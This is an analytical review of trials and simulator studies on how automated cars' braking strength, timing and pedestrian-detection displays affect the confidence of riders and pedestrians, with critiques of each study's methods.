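The number of statistical tests is a smaller concern than it first appears. In the 2023 version of the study, Izquierdo and colleagues compared every pair of stops in both directions, using one-sided tests with a 5% threshold. Each test looks for a difference in only one direction, so running both gives each pair about a 10% chance of a false positive. With 12 comparisons for each of six questions, they ran 72 tests, so three or four would be significant on average even if nothing had any effect.

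The 2024 journal version applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. All the significant differences in riders' confidence remained significant, but gentle braking no longer significantly raised pedestrians' confidence when the lights were off.

Some of the significant results mean very little, however. One question was whether the display had improved riders' confidence, and the team recorded a 0 for every rider who hadn't seen a display. Even a rider who answered "not at all" after seeing it scored 1, so the runs with the display were bound to score higher.

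The researchers' conclusion is also broader than their abstract. In the abstract, they write that the in-cabin display raises passengers' confidence only with aggressive braking. In the conclusion, they write that the displays combined with gentle braking help increase the confidence of both passengers and pedestrians. The abstract is the better guide, because although gentle braking with the displays produced more confidence than aggressive braking, it didn't make passengers significantly more confident than gentle braking alone.

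Riders' general confidence in using automated vehicles also rose over the session, from an average of 4.6 to 5.2 out of 7. It rose for 18 people, 14 of them by only one point. Some increase was reasonable, since by then everyone had seen the car stop eight times, four from inside and four from the kerb. But no comparison group answered the questions twice without taking part, so the increase can't be attributed to the braking, the displays or the ride.

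### How hard is hard braking?

Izquierdo and colleagues describe even their aggressive braking as conservative, and other research supports them. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people were comfortable with peak decelerations of between 0.5 and 1.3 m/s². One of these experiments, in which a real automated car stopped from 30 km/h, led to a recommended limit of 1.0 m/s². The gentle stop at Alcalá falls within the 0.5 to 1.3 range, and the hard stop is somewhat above it. With the displays off, 19 of the 32 riders called the hard braking "somewhat aggressive", five "quite aggressive" and none "too aggressive".

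Horn and colleagues drove 36 people around a German test track in an automated car that slowed for curves, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign. Its deceleration peaked at 1.0 or 1.5 m/s², depending on the braking pattern, and participants rated all the patterns as comfortable. The 1.5 m/s² peak was close to the deceleration in the hard stop at Alcalá, which three quarters of riders there found aggressive.

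The difference may be due to the absence of pedestrians on the German track. Another possible reason is jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, which riders feel as a jolt when braking begins suddenly. Horn and colleagues cite research in which jerk affected comfort more than deceleration did, and they designed their braking to build up gradually. The Alcalá team programmed a constant deceleration and doesn't report how abruptly the braking began, so some riders may have been reacting to a jolt.

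Riders on the German track were just as comfortable when a task kept their eyes off the road, although they felt the car's movements less strongly. The Alcalá riders only watched. A robotaxi passenger reading a message might be less bothered by the same hard stop, or might be startled to look up and find someone in front of the car.

A later trial used harder braking and did include a pedestrian. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026) had 41 people on a test track rate a real automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². At the crossing, the researchers also varied how long the approaching pedestrian was visible. Participants generally preferred the two lower rates but accepted 3.5 m/s² when the pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly.

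The gentlest braking in that trial was almost as strong as the hardest at Alcalá. How hard a car can brake before it feels wrong to people depends partly on what else they have experienced that day and partly on whether the braking seems necessary. From 30 km/h, a deceleration of 3.5 m/s² stops a car in about 10 metres. A good driver would brake that hard if someone stepped out from behind a van, but it looks careless if the person has been in plain view for five seconds. At Alcalá the pedestrian was already standing near the crossing as the car approached, so riders had little reason to excuse the late braking.

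This makes it risky for a developer to set one comfortable braking limit for every stop. Riders may accept hard braking for something unexpected if they can see what it was. However, the trial by Carlowitz and colleagues measured how riders perceived the braking, and a rider can accept a hard stop as justified but still trust the car less afterwards.

### The Bristol trial

The Bristol trial was the third in VENTURER, a UK government-funded research project. Parkin and colleagues recruited 134 people who mainly drove, cycled or walked. ITS International's *Trust me, I'm a driverless car* (2018) lists 49 drivers, 45 cyclists and 40 pedestrians. On the road, only the drivers sat in the car, while the others watched from the pavement. The drivers had no driving task, so they were effectively passengers. They sat in the front right-hand seat, where a British driver normally sits, but the car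 was left-hand drive, so they had no steering wheel in front of them.

The car was a modified Land Rover called the Wildcat. Kent, Pipe and colleagues (2020), in *A Connected Autonomous Vehicle Testbed*, explain that the project first tried software that continuously worked out the best path and speed. Its calculation time varied too much for a trial in which every participant had to have the same experience, so the team switched to a simpler planner that followed the middle of the lane and changed speed smoothly. Sensors covered separate zones around the car, so a pedestrian crossing from the left would pass through the front-left, front and front-right zones in turn.

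Each lap of the closed campus roads included seven events. In one, the car stopped at a zebra crossing for a team member pushing a dummy child in a pushchair. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every event, over three laps. Weather, technical problems and people's availability reduced the sample to 95 participants who completed at least two laps, including 35 inside the car.

At the zebra crossing, average trust was lower when the car stopped for the pedestrian (8.1) than when the crossing was empty (8.4). The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.26 standard deviations. Parkin and colleagues had expected trust to be higher when the car had to yield, because participants would see it behave safely.

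Most of the fall came from the people inside the car, whose average dropped from 8.6 to 7.9. Among the onlookers, the pedestrians' average fell from 8.5 to 8.2 and the cyclists' stayed at 8.2. The differences between the groups were not significant, so they do not show that stopping for a pedestrian worries riders more than onlookers. Everyone inside the car was mainly a driver, so even a real difference could reflect their driving habits instead of where they were sitting.

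The researchers suggest that the pedestrian reminded participants of the risk. The ratings for the other events give some reason to doubt this. The table lists all seven events in the order participants experienced them. The simulator column covers everyone who completed two laps in the simulator, since all of them sat inside the cabin.

| Event | Trust inside the car (35 people) | Trust in the simulator (110 people) |
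|---|---|---|
| Driving over an empty zebra crossing | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Turning into an empty side road | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Turning after yielding to a pedestrian | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Turning after yielding to a cyclist | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Yielding to a cyclist before passing a parked car | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Passing a parked car | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Stopping for a pedestrian at the zebra crossing | 7.9 | 8.1 |

On the road, the rating for stopping at the zebra crossing (7.9) was close to those for the turns and the parked car (8.0 to 8.3). The empty crossing, where the car only had to drive straight on, was rated higher, at 8.6. Riders may have found this the easiest task to trust the car with. Seeing a pedestrian does not seem to lower trust in general, since the ratings at the side road were nearly the same with a pedestrian (8.0) and without one (8.1).

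The empty crossing always came first and the crossing with the pedestrian always came last, so the five events in between may also have affected the comparison. In Scharringa's data, riders' ratings did not differ significantly when the pedestrian crossed. The safest reading of the Bristol result is that riders trusted the car about as much when it stopped for a pedestrian as when it did anything else that required judgement.

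### The same stops in a simulator

The simulator was a stationary car cabin surrounded by large screens, and it ran the same decision-making software as the real car. It produced the opposite result at the zebra crossing. Average trust was 7.3 when the crossing was empty and 8.1 when the car stopped for a pedestrian, a medium-sized difference of 0.58 standard deviations.

Parkin and colleagues attribute this to the surprise of setting off, which had lowered the rating for the empty crossing. Surprise can't be the whole explanation, because the empty crossing was still rated lowest on the second lap. It also came first on the road, yet received the highest rating there. Perhaps acceleration that people can see and hear but not feel is more unsettling than real acceleration.

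The 76 people who completed both versions rated the empty crossing a point higher on the road (8.5) than in the simulator (7.5). When the car stopped for the pedestrian, their ratings were nearly identical, at 8.1 on the road and 8.2 in the simulator.

This is encouraging for simulator research, but the Bristol trial varied whether the car had to stop, not how hard it braked. Average responses in the simulator and the real car could match for a smooth stop even if they would differ for a harsh one, because a simulator cabin that doesn't move cannot reproduce the force that pushes a rider against the seat belt.

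*Human&vehicle-in-the-loop test method in human factors research on automated vehicles* (Steimle, Stange and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of how passengers see an automated vehicle's encounters with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. One study used online videos, two used driving simulators, and two combined a real moving vehicle with simulated traffic. The real vehicle produced the same pattern of results as the video and the simulator in a scenario that involved speeding up or slowing down, but not in one that involved sideways movement. Simulator results about braking for a pedestrian are therefore more likely to hold on the road than results about steering around one.

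### Safety drivers and staged pedestrians

Both field trials had a safety driver, unlike a robotaxi ride. At Alcalá, the safety driver sat next to the rider, and a supervisor in the back seat had access to an emergency stop. The sun visor hid the safety driver, presumably from the pedestrian rather than from the rider in the next seat. The team told riders that the safety driver was there to meet legal requirements and would intervene only to prevent "critical and imminent damage".

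A rider would want someone to intervene if the car might not stop for a pedestrian. Suppose a rider thinks the car has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to stop when it brakes late and a 1 in 1,000 chance when it brakes early. If the rider expects the safety driver to catch nine failures out of ten, the risks fall to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Both now seem small, so the rider has less reason to rate the two stops differently. Without a safety driver, riders might have been less confident overall, and their confidence might have differed more between gentle and hard braking.

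The safety driver could affect riders' sense of safety in either direction. A rider who sees the driver reach for the wheel during a late stop will become more worried, while a relaxed driver might be reassuring. Neither team reports measuring whether riders watched the safety driver. Comparisons between stops are more reliable than the absolute scores because a safety driver was present at every stop.

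In Bristol, the safety driver also talked to the riders, dealing with seat belts and explaining what to do if they wanted to stop the trial. Kent and colleagues mention that the driver had a dashboard screen with live information about the automation. A rider in the next seat may have been able to see it, so some participants may have had a basic in-cabin display that the analysis doesn't take into account.

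The pedestrians also differed from those in ordinary traffic because they were actors. For safety and insurance reasons, the Bristol team could not let participants step in front of the car. Using actors made the encounters more uniform, but riders could assume that a team member would stay out of danger. By the third lap, riders also knew that someone with a pushchair would be waiting at the last crossing. Parkin and colleagues acknowledge that participants expected to see only the same seven events.

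At Alcalá, the pedestrian was another participant, who could hesitate, cross early or stay on the kerb. This was closer to real traffic but gave the team less control over what each rider saw. Two riders could experience identical braking while one watched a confident pedestrian and the other watched someone wait until the car had almost stopped. Since the team had recruited friends and relatives, some riders may also have known the pedestrian.

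Neither trial compared a car that handled pedestrians well with one that handled them badly, so neither can show whether riders' trust was well calibrated. The opening run at Alcalá came closest, but Izquierdo and colleagues left the answers from that run out of their tables. Those answers could show how far confidence falls when the car does not stop, and how much returns after the first successful stop.

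## Simulator experiments on how the car brakes

Researchers can stop a simulated car two metres from a pedestrian without endangering anyone. Bellet and colleagues used a simulator in Lyon to compare eight ways of yielding, including an emergency stop with braking about two and a half times as hard as the hardest at Alcalá. All 40 participants judged the stops both from inside the car and from the pavement.

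### Eight ways of stopping

Half the participants were young adults (average age 25.1) and half were older people (average age 67.5), and all drove regularly. As riders, they sat in the driver's seat of a simulator cabin. Four small cylinders moved the cabin enough to convey different strengths of braking. As pedestrians, they wore a virtual-reality headset and stood beside a stream of traffic until an automated car stopped for them. They judged the stop but did not cross. The road had no zebra crossing, and the pedestrian waited quietly on the pavement.

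The car braked in one of four patterns:

- Even: it braked steadily over 28 metres.
- Strong then smooth: it braked hard at first and then eased off, which might help pedestrians notice the braking sooner.
- Smooth then strong: it started gently and braked harder later, which might be more comfortable for riders.
- Emergency: it braked very hard over 8 metres, like an automatic emergency braking system.

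All the braking patterns except the emergency stop came from observations of real drivers in a 30 km/h zone. Each pattern ended either 5 metres or 2 metres from the pedestrian. The table shows what the even and emergency stops involve at 30 km/h.

| Braking pattern | Deceleration | Time to collision when braking starts, stopping 5 m away | The same, stopping 2 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, over 28 m | 1.2 m/s² | 4.0 s | 3.6 s |
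| Emergency, over 8 m | 4.3 m/s² | 1.6 s | 1.2 s |

Bellet and colleagues describe the emergency stop as using the maximum braking power of a real car. Most cars can brake about twice as hard as 4.3 m/s² on a dry road, so either the virtual car was going faster than 30 km/h or the stop was gentler than they intended.

The emergency stop also began 20 metres later than the even one, so a low rating could reflect the longer wait before braking as well as the force of the braking. The same is true of the hard stop at Alcalá.

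### What made a stop feel safe

Even braking, strong-then-smooth braking and smooth-then-strong braking all scored above 80 out of 100 when the car had no displays and stopped 5 metres away. Riders and pedestrians both gave these high scores, so a pattern meant to help one group did not noticeably bother the other. The emergency stop at 2 metres scored lowest, and riders gave it 31.

Both age groups felt safer when the car stopped at 5 metres than at 2. The extra distance leaves more room for error. If the car braked 10% less strongly than planned, the 28-metre stop would take about 31 metres. That would use up a 2-metre gap but leave almost 2 metres of a 5-metre one.

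The score of 31 is for emergency braking that wasn't needed, since the pedestrian was standing still. The researchers expected participants to find such braking inappropriate. In the track trial by Carlowitz and colleagues, people accepted harder braking when the pedestrian came into view unexpectedly. Riders might well give the same 8-metre stop a much higher score if a child had just run into the road.

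Before the rides, the researchers told participants that a car manufacturer's actual algorithm was driving the simulated car. This may have made participants more trusting in general, but it shouldn't have affected how they ranked the stops.

### Why older people judged the same stop differently

Young participants gave similar ratings from inside the car and from the pavement. Older participants rated the emergency stops much lower from inside than from the pavement, by 36 points when the car stopped at 5 metres and by 22 points when it stopped at 2 metres.

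Bellet and colleagues think that older people on the pavement had trouble seeing how abruptly the car braked. A pedestrian facing an oncoming car has to judge how quickly it is slowing down almost entirely from how its image grows. Earlier research suggests that older people find it harder to judge the speed of approaching vehicles. Riders don't have to rely on the car's growing image, because they feel the cabin move and see the road pass more slowly.

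This could explain why older pedestrians gave the 5-metre emergency stop 67 points and young pedestrians gave it 51. It doesn't explain why older riders rated that stop significantly lower than young riders did. The older riders' score was about 31, while the young riders' score was presumably close to the 51 they gave as pedestrians. Older people may find a jolt more unpleasant or more worrying.

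Older riders also rated the even stop at 2 metres significantly lower than young riders did. The braking was the same as in the even stop at 5 metres, where the age groups didn't differ significantly. The smaller gap therefore seems to have bothered older riders more than the force did. However, with 20 people in each group and many comparisons, this single difference could be due to chance.

The equipment may also have contributed. Everyone used the headset as a pedestrian and the cabin as a rider, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of the device. If older participants found the image in the headset harder to see, it would have hidden the abruptness of the braking from them in particular. Repeating the rides with the cylinders switched off would show how much it matters that riders feel the braking.

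Horn and colleagues found no effect of age on comfort in a real automated car, but their oldest participant was 63 and the car never made an emergency stop. An operator that tests its braking only on young adults could still miss a problem that affects people in their late sixties.

### Adding the displays

Participants then judged the same eight stops with displays added. The car showed a pictogram on its grille and projected a crosswalk onto the road. The crosswalk blinked amber while the car slowed and turned green once it had stopped. Riders could see the crosswalk through the windscreen, where a head-up display also outlined the pedestrian in amber and then green.

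The displays did little to change which stops people considered safe. They raised pedestrians' ratings of two of the 2-metre stops above 80. With the displays, the two age groups of riders no longer differed significantly in their ratings of the emergency stops, which both groups considered unsafe.

Bellet and colleagues credit the external display with bringing the age groups closer together. For riders, the outline on the windscreen is just as plausible a cause, because it always appeared with the projected crosswalk. Practice could also explain the change, because everyone had already experienced and rated each stop without the displays before seeing it with them. The difference between the age groups was no longer significant, but that is weak evidence that the gap closed, especially in such small groups.

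Older riders found the displays more useful and better timed than young riders did. Both groups said they would accept an automated car more readily with the displays than without them. But they rated their acceptance of both versions after trying the displays, when they could probably tell which answer the researchers wanted.

The display that Izquierdo and colleagues tested at Alcalá helped riders during a 4.8-second hard stop. Stopping from 30 km/h in 8 metres takes only 1.9 seconds, so a display that appears when braking starts has little time to reassure riders.

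### How much deceleration riders tolerate

Most research on comfortable braking leaves out pedestrians. For *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (2023), De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues had 23 people sit in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and no simulated traffic. Each person felt 136 short pushes forwards, backwards or sideways, and rated the discomfort of each push relative to a typical one, which counted as 100. Afterwards, participants said which numbers matched seven labels, from "excellent" to "terrible".

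The researchers used these answers to calculate the strongest forward push that people would typically describe with each label. The last column below converts each limit into the distance a car would need to stop from 30 km/h.

| Label | Peak acceleration up to | Stopping distance from 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 m/s² | 124 m |
| Very good | 0.56 m/s² | 62 m |
| Good | 0.89 m/s² | 39 m |
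| So-so | 1.23 m/s² | 28 m |
| Bad | 1.89 m/s² | 18 m |
| Very bad | 2.12 m/s² | 16 m |

Anything stronger counts as "terrible", although this last limit is extrapolated because the strongest push tested was 2 m/s². The limits were 0.1 m/s² lower for backward pushes, which are more like braking.

These limits are too strict for a car approaching a crossing. An "excellent" stop would have to begin 124 metres away, long before the car could detect whether a pedestrian wanted to cross. The even stop in Lyon would be "so-so" at best, yet people there considered it very safe when it ended 5 metres from the pedestrian. On the German track, where there were no pedestrians, riders rated comfort above 6 out of 7 when braking peaked at 1.5 m/s², which is "bad" by the standards of the eyes-closed experiment.

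Participants in the eyes-closed experiment said that not knowing what was coming was itself uncomfortable, but a rider who sees a crossing ahead expects the car to slow down. Each push also differed from ordinary braking because it reversed direction halfway through and lasted at most about two and a half seconds.

### Jerk and the start of braking

*Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021), a simulator study of drivers, uses limits on jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) from earlier research. It classifies jerk of up to 1 metre per second cubed (m/s³) as comfortable, up to 2 m/s³ as acceptable and anything higher as unsafe.

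De Winkel and colleagues tested jerks of up to 15 m/s³ and found, to their surprise, that higher jerk tended to go with less discomfort. This was true of 12 of the 23 participants, while six showed the opposite pattern. The likely reason is that the sharper pushes were also shorter. For a push that rises and falls in a sine wave, the peak jerk is:

peak jerk = 2π × peak acceleration / duration

With a peak acceleration of 1 m/s², doubling the jerk from 4 to 8 m/s³ shortens the push from 1.6 to 0.8 seconds. Some participants said that the sharpest pushes were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger jolt. A car stopping for a pedestrian has to keep braking after the initial jolt, so these results don't show that riders would welcome an abrupt start to braking.

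Limiting jerk also means the car has to start braking earlier. From 30 km/h, a car that could reach a deceleration of 1.74 m/s² instantly would stop in 20 metres. If it builds up at 1 m/s³ instead, the car needs about 27 metres, even without easing off at the end. In an emergency, the car can't keep to such limits. Reaching 4.3 m/s² at a jerk of 2 m/s³ would take 2.2 seconds, which is longer than the entire 8-metre stop would take.

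Some developers build comfort limits into software that learns to drive. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, 2026) uses limits on acceleration and jerk based on "normal" and "aggressive" driver profiles. The profiles allow stronger braking than acceleration because people tolerate braking better. Such limits need an exception for a pedestrian who steps out without warning.

### Driving style with a pedestrian ahead

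In the experiment by van Elburg and colleagues, the pedestrian made riders less comfortable only when the car drove dynamically. The time to collision fell faster and further in the dynamic style. All 32 participants could tell the two styles apart when the pedestrian was there, but seven misidentified them when the road was empty.

The researchers explain this by perceived risk, which depends on how likely an accident seems and how bad it would be. If the car is already slowing calmly, a collision seems so unlikely that its severity hardly matters. But if the car is still approaching fast, the rider can imagine it failing to stop, and hitting a person would be far worse than overshooting a stop sign.

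This suggests that developers can't find the right braking for a crossing by testing on an empty road. A style that riders find sporty at a stop sign may frighten them when someone is in front of the car. The calm style can also build trust. Some participants said that seeing the car brake in good time for the pedestrian had made them trust it more.

### Braking too late and braking too early

Horn and colleagues studied on a test track how riders react to the timing of braking when no pedestrian is involved. They recorded a professional chauffeur, who lifted off the accelerator, coasted for about two seconds and then braked gradually. They programmed a gentle version of this pattern, with a peak deceleration of 1.0 m/s², and a harder one that started later and peaked at 1.5 m/s².

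Riders' comfort ratings for the two versions didn't differ significantly, but significantly more riders ranked the gentle version first when they watched the road. In interviews, riders more often said the harder version braked too late, and some called it risky or unsafe. They described the gentle version in words such as "safe" and "anticipatory".

However, riders don't always want the earliest and gentlest braking. Horn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Scherer and colleagues (2016) in which a real automated car stopped at stop signs. Participants found braking that peaked at 0.81 m/s² less pleasant than braking that peaked at 1.35 m/s², and thought the gentler braking began too soon. The two braking patterns also had different shapes, so the early start may not have been the only reason participants liked the gentler one less. Some riders in Horn and colleagues' study wanted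 a brisk stop at the stop sign so that they could get going again, particularly as there was no other traffic.

A pedestrian gives riders a better reason to accept an early stop, but even then they may not want maximum caution. Van Elburg and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Peintner and colleagues (2024) in which riders preferred a defensive style for some types of pedestrian crossing but not others. That simulator didn't move, however, so riders could choose the aggressive style without feeling it.

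Needless braking is worse when it is hard. The robot buses in *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* braked suddenly whenever their sensors detected any traffic risk. The researchers warn that this can make passengers feel unsafe even if it doesn't cause more accidents, and standing passengers may fall. When the bus stops as a precaution, passengers who can't see a hazard may conclude that something has gone wrong.

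The chauffeur's method is a possible compromise. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h, 40 metres from where it would have to stop, and it is unclear whether a pedestrian will cross. The car could slow by 0.5 m/s² for two seconds while it tracks the pedestrian. If the pedestrian then starts to cross, the car can stop by braking at 1.1 m/s², instead of the 1.5 m/s² it would need if it had kept its speed. If the pedestrian stays on the kerb, the car has slowed by only 3.6 km/h.

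The Lyon ratings suggest that riders would accept this, because the smooth-then-strong stop scored above 80 at 5 metres. But the car in Lyon always stopped for someone who wanted to cross. It is less clear how riders would feel about a car that slowed slightly for everyone near the kerb, which could mean every few seconds on a busy shopping street.

### What a simulator can't reproduce

A simulator cannot reproduce a long stop just by moving the cabin. A car that brakes from 30 km/h and stops in 20 metres ends up 20 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed, so the cabin would need 20 metres of track. Most moving platforms can travel less than one or two metres, as Bos, Nooij and Souman (2021) point out in *(Im)possibilities of studying carsickness in a driving simulator*.

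Many simulators therefore tilt the cabin forwards so that gravity pulls riders against the seat belt. To imitate a deceleration of 1.74 m/s², the cabin has to tilt by about 10 degrees. Operators usually limit the tilt to 2 or 3 degrees per second so that riders don't notice it. At that rate, the cabin needs at least 3.4 seconds to reach the right angle, in a stop that lasts 4.8 seconds. An 8-metre emergency stop would require a tilt of 26 degrees, which would take almost nine seconds.

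In their work on carsickness, Bos and colleagues also question how far comfort results from moving simulators apply to real cars. In *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research*, 25 passengers took the same ride in a simulator and a real car, and felt sicker in the car. The comfort limits from the eyes-closed experiment have a related weakness, because the platform could move only half a metre either way and so could not reproduce long, firm braking.

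Researchers who use simulators that don't move sometimes compensate by making the traffic more threatening. In *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort*, which involved only cars, the vehicle ahead braked at up to 12.5 m/s² on a motorway, harder than most cars can brake. The results may show what makes riders uneasy, but not how much braking they would tolerate on the road.

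In Bristol, simulator and road results matched closely for smooth stops. But the Lyon cabin had only limited movement, so the emergency stops there might have scored even lower in a real car.

The similar scores for the three ordinary patterns are harder to interpret. The patterns differed mainly in when the car braked hardest, and a cabin on four small cylinders would convey that poorly. Riders may not mind whether a car brakes hard at the beginning or the end of a stop, or they may have been unable to feel the difference.

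## Virtual-reality and video experiments on showing detected pedestrians

Most experiments on showing riders what the car has detected use a virtual-reality headset or an online video, because researchers can test a display without putting anyone in a moving car. This means participants don't feel the car brake. In the Alcalá study, braking affected riders' confidence more than the screen did, so experiments without it may overstate how much displays matter on the road.

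Nearly all of these experiments come from Ulm University in Germany, and Mark Colley led many of them. They share colours, questionnaires and a simulated city, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated experiments would.

### What a display can show

A display can show the result of the car's detection, prediction or planning, and how certain that result is:

- Detection: an outline or symbol marks the pedestrian. The rider learns that the car has detected the person, but not whether it will stop.
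- Prediction: the symbol changes colour depending on whether the software expects the person to cross or stay on the pavement.
- Uncertainty: a separate colour, a fading line or a percentage shows that a prediction may be wrong.
- Planned path: a line on the road ahead shows where the car is about to go.

When the research began, Tesla's screen showed pedestrians only once they were on the road, according to *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Bräuner and colleagues, 2020). Waymo's also showed pedestrians at the kerb, but neither screen showed what they were predicted to do.

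The team designed a display that put an empty circle over every pedestrian within 35 metres of the car and, within 30 metres, coloured the circle to show the pedestrian's predicted intention. At 30 km/h, a car covers those distances in 4.2 and 3.6 seconds. A car making the gentle 40-metre stop from Alcalá would already be braking when the circle appeared, so the circle would serve as an explanation for the braking rather than advance notice of it.

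### Tablet or windscreen

Colley and colleagues tested the circles on 15 people, 12 of them students, who wore a headset and sat in a simulated Tesla. The car drove itself through a city for five minutes at a time while pedestrians crossed, some of them away from crosswalks. Everyone experienced five versions, in an order that varied from person to person. One had no display, and the other four showed the circles in either two or three colours, either on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard or directly above pedestrians' heads in the view through the windscreen (augmented reality).

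In the two-colour version, purple meant that the software had recognised the pedestrian's intention and yellow meant that it had not. In the three-colour version, dark blue meant crossing, light blue meant staying on the pavement and yellow meant unclear. The two-colour version does not show whether the pedestrian intends to cross, which is what a rider most wants to know. The same purple circle appears over someone about to step out and someone standing and chatting.

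Average trust was 3.86 out of 7 without a display and 5.33 with three colours on the windscreen, the only version that raised trust significantly compared with no display. Overall, people trusted the car more with windscreen circles than with the tablet, and more with three colours than with two, but both differences only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049 and 0.04).

Mental workload was low in every version, ranging on a 20-point scale from 2.99 with three colours on the windscreen to 5.51 with two colours on the tablet. The three-colour windscreen version took significantly less effort than either tablet version. To use the tablet, people had to match each dot to a person on the street, and one participant complained that there wasn't always time to do this.

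Participants also ranked the five versions from best (1) to worst (5). Three colours on the windscreen ranked best, followed by two colours on the windscreen (an average rank of 2.47), three colours on the tablet (3.27), no display (4.00) and two colours on the tablet (4.07). The paper gives the top version's average rank as 0.83, which is impossible when 1 is the best rank. The other four averages imply that it should be about 1.2.

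Participants estimated how far away the car could detect a pedestrian, and the correct answer was 35 metres. Their estimates averaged about 24 metres without a display and 33 metres with two colours on the tablet, which was the least popular display and the only one that differed significantly from no display on this question. A display can therefore give riders a more accurate idea of what the car can do even if they would not choose it.

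Participants thought the car was better at recognising pedestrians when the display showed the circles, but they rated its steering and braking about the same with every version. This is reasonable, since only the display changed between versions.

However, the simulation already contained every pedestrian's path, so the team had to program a few unclear cases to make the system seem imperfect. The circles still marked every pedestrian within range. The rise in trust shows how people respond to a display that is almost always right, and it may not apply to software that has to detect pedestrians with cameras.

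### A missing symbol

The Ulm video experiment tested what happens when the same kind of display fails. *Intelligent Mobility in the City* analysed answers from 65 people aged 18 to 60, who watched 20-second computer-generated videos of a car driving at up to 30 km/h. In each of the eight main scenes, a pedestrian stepped into the road 7.7 metres ahead of the car, where there was no crosswalk. Stopping from 30 km/h in that distance would require braking at 4.5 m/s², about as hard as the emergency stop in Lyon, though the car may have already slowed down when the pedestrian stepped out.

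The eight scenes covered every combination of three factors: whether a dark blue circle appeared over the crossing pedestrian, whether the pedestrian was looking at a phone, and whether the street was quiet or busy. Four extra videos made the pattern harder to guess. The table gives the average ratings for each factor.

| Rating | Symbol shown | Symbol missing | No phone | Phone | Quiet street | Busy street |
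|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.76 | 4.34 | 4.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 | 4.56 |
| How critical the situation was (1–10) | 4.23 | 5.77 | 4.86 | 5.14 | 4.98 | 5.02 |
| Willingness to take over (0–100) | 26 | 47 | 34 | 38 | 36 | 37 |

The missing symbol had by far the largest effect, although the car braked safely every time. Of those who decided to take over when the symbol was missing, an average of 61% gave its absence as a reason. Viewers were about as certain of their decisions with the symbol as without it (7.9 and 7.7 out of 10), so the missing symbol seems to have changed their minds rather than confused them.

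Whether viewers were right to trust the car less depends on whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or only failed to display the detection. The researchers describe the failure as a visualisation error that posed very little risk, but they also write that the emergency braking assistant made the stop safe in those scenes. This suggests that the normal system had missed the pedestrian and a backup had compensated. The videos didn't show viewers which kind of failure had occurred.

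The researchers also suggest testing a display that wrongly marks a crossing pedestrian as staying on the pavement. This might alarm viewers even more than a missing symbol, because it would show that the software had detected the person but interpreted their behaviour incorrectly.

### The pedestrian looking at a phone

Viewers trusted the car significantly less, and were more willing to take over, when the pedestrian was looking at a phone, but only if the street was quiet and the display worked. In that scene, 47% would have taken over if the pedestrian was looking at a phone, compared with 20% if the pedestrian had no phone. When the symbol was missing from the display, the phone made no significant difference, probably because the missing symbol already worried viewers.

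The dark blue circle correctly showed that the software predicted the person would cross, but this did not reassure everyone. One viewer said they would not have been sure that the system would recognise the intention of someone looking at a phone. Such doubts are sensible in general, because software often uses head direction to predict whether a pedestrian will cross, but in this case the display had already shown the prediction. Among viewers who chose to take over in that scene, 23% said that the pedestrian had crossed unexpectedly. They may have wanted to know that the car was about to brake, which the circle did not show.

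It is less clear why the phone had no effect on the busy street. The 15 other pedestrians may have distracted viewers from it. A car in the opposite lane also stopped for the person crossing, which gave viewers a second sign of what was about to happen. The two streets therefore differed in more than crowding.

The evidence that the phone mattered only on the quiet street is strongest for willingness to take over, where the three factors interacted (p = 0.034). For trust, the researchers analysed the two streets separately because the averages looked different.

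### Viewers in the driver's seat

The participants took the role of drivers. They all had driving licences, watched videos showing the view from the driver's seat, and after each video first answered how likely they would have been to take over.

The takeover results therefore can't be applied directly to riders, who can't brake. Their trust might even fall further. *Intelligent Mobility in the City* describes a simulator experiment by Seet and colleagues (2020) in which an automated car sometimes failed to slow properly at junctions. Trust fell when participants were in a fully automated car, but not when they could take over, which they often did to avoid danger. Being able to correct a mistake may have protected their trust.

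Riders may also look at the display less than the viewers did. The viewers had learned what the colours meant, passed a short test and then watched a series of pedestrians cross the road. A passenger answering messages might not notice that a circle was missing.

### Showing what real software detects

Several later experiments used the output of real perception software, including its mistakes. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) coloured in the objects a neural network had detected. Viewers had a better sense of what was happening around the car and a higher opinion of its ability to recognise things, but their trust and workload didn't increase.

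In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) compared displays of detection, prediction and the planned path. They filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm and made eight versions of the video, one for each combination of the three displays, including one with none. Each of 216 people watched one version. One neural network generated the coloured objects and another the circles over pedestrians, while the researchers drew the cars' paths by hand.

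Showing predictions made the display more tiring and the car seem less capable:

| Rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1–20) | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| The car recognises all pedestrians (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| There were too many visualisations (1–7) | 2.5 | 4.2 |

Viewers' trust did not change significantly when they saw the software's predictions, but it was lower when they saw the car's planned path (3.11 out of 5) than when they did not (3.54). The researchers concluded that people trusted automated vehicles too much, because viewers who could not see the predictions assumed that the software recognised pedestrians better.

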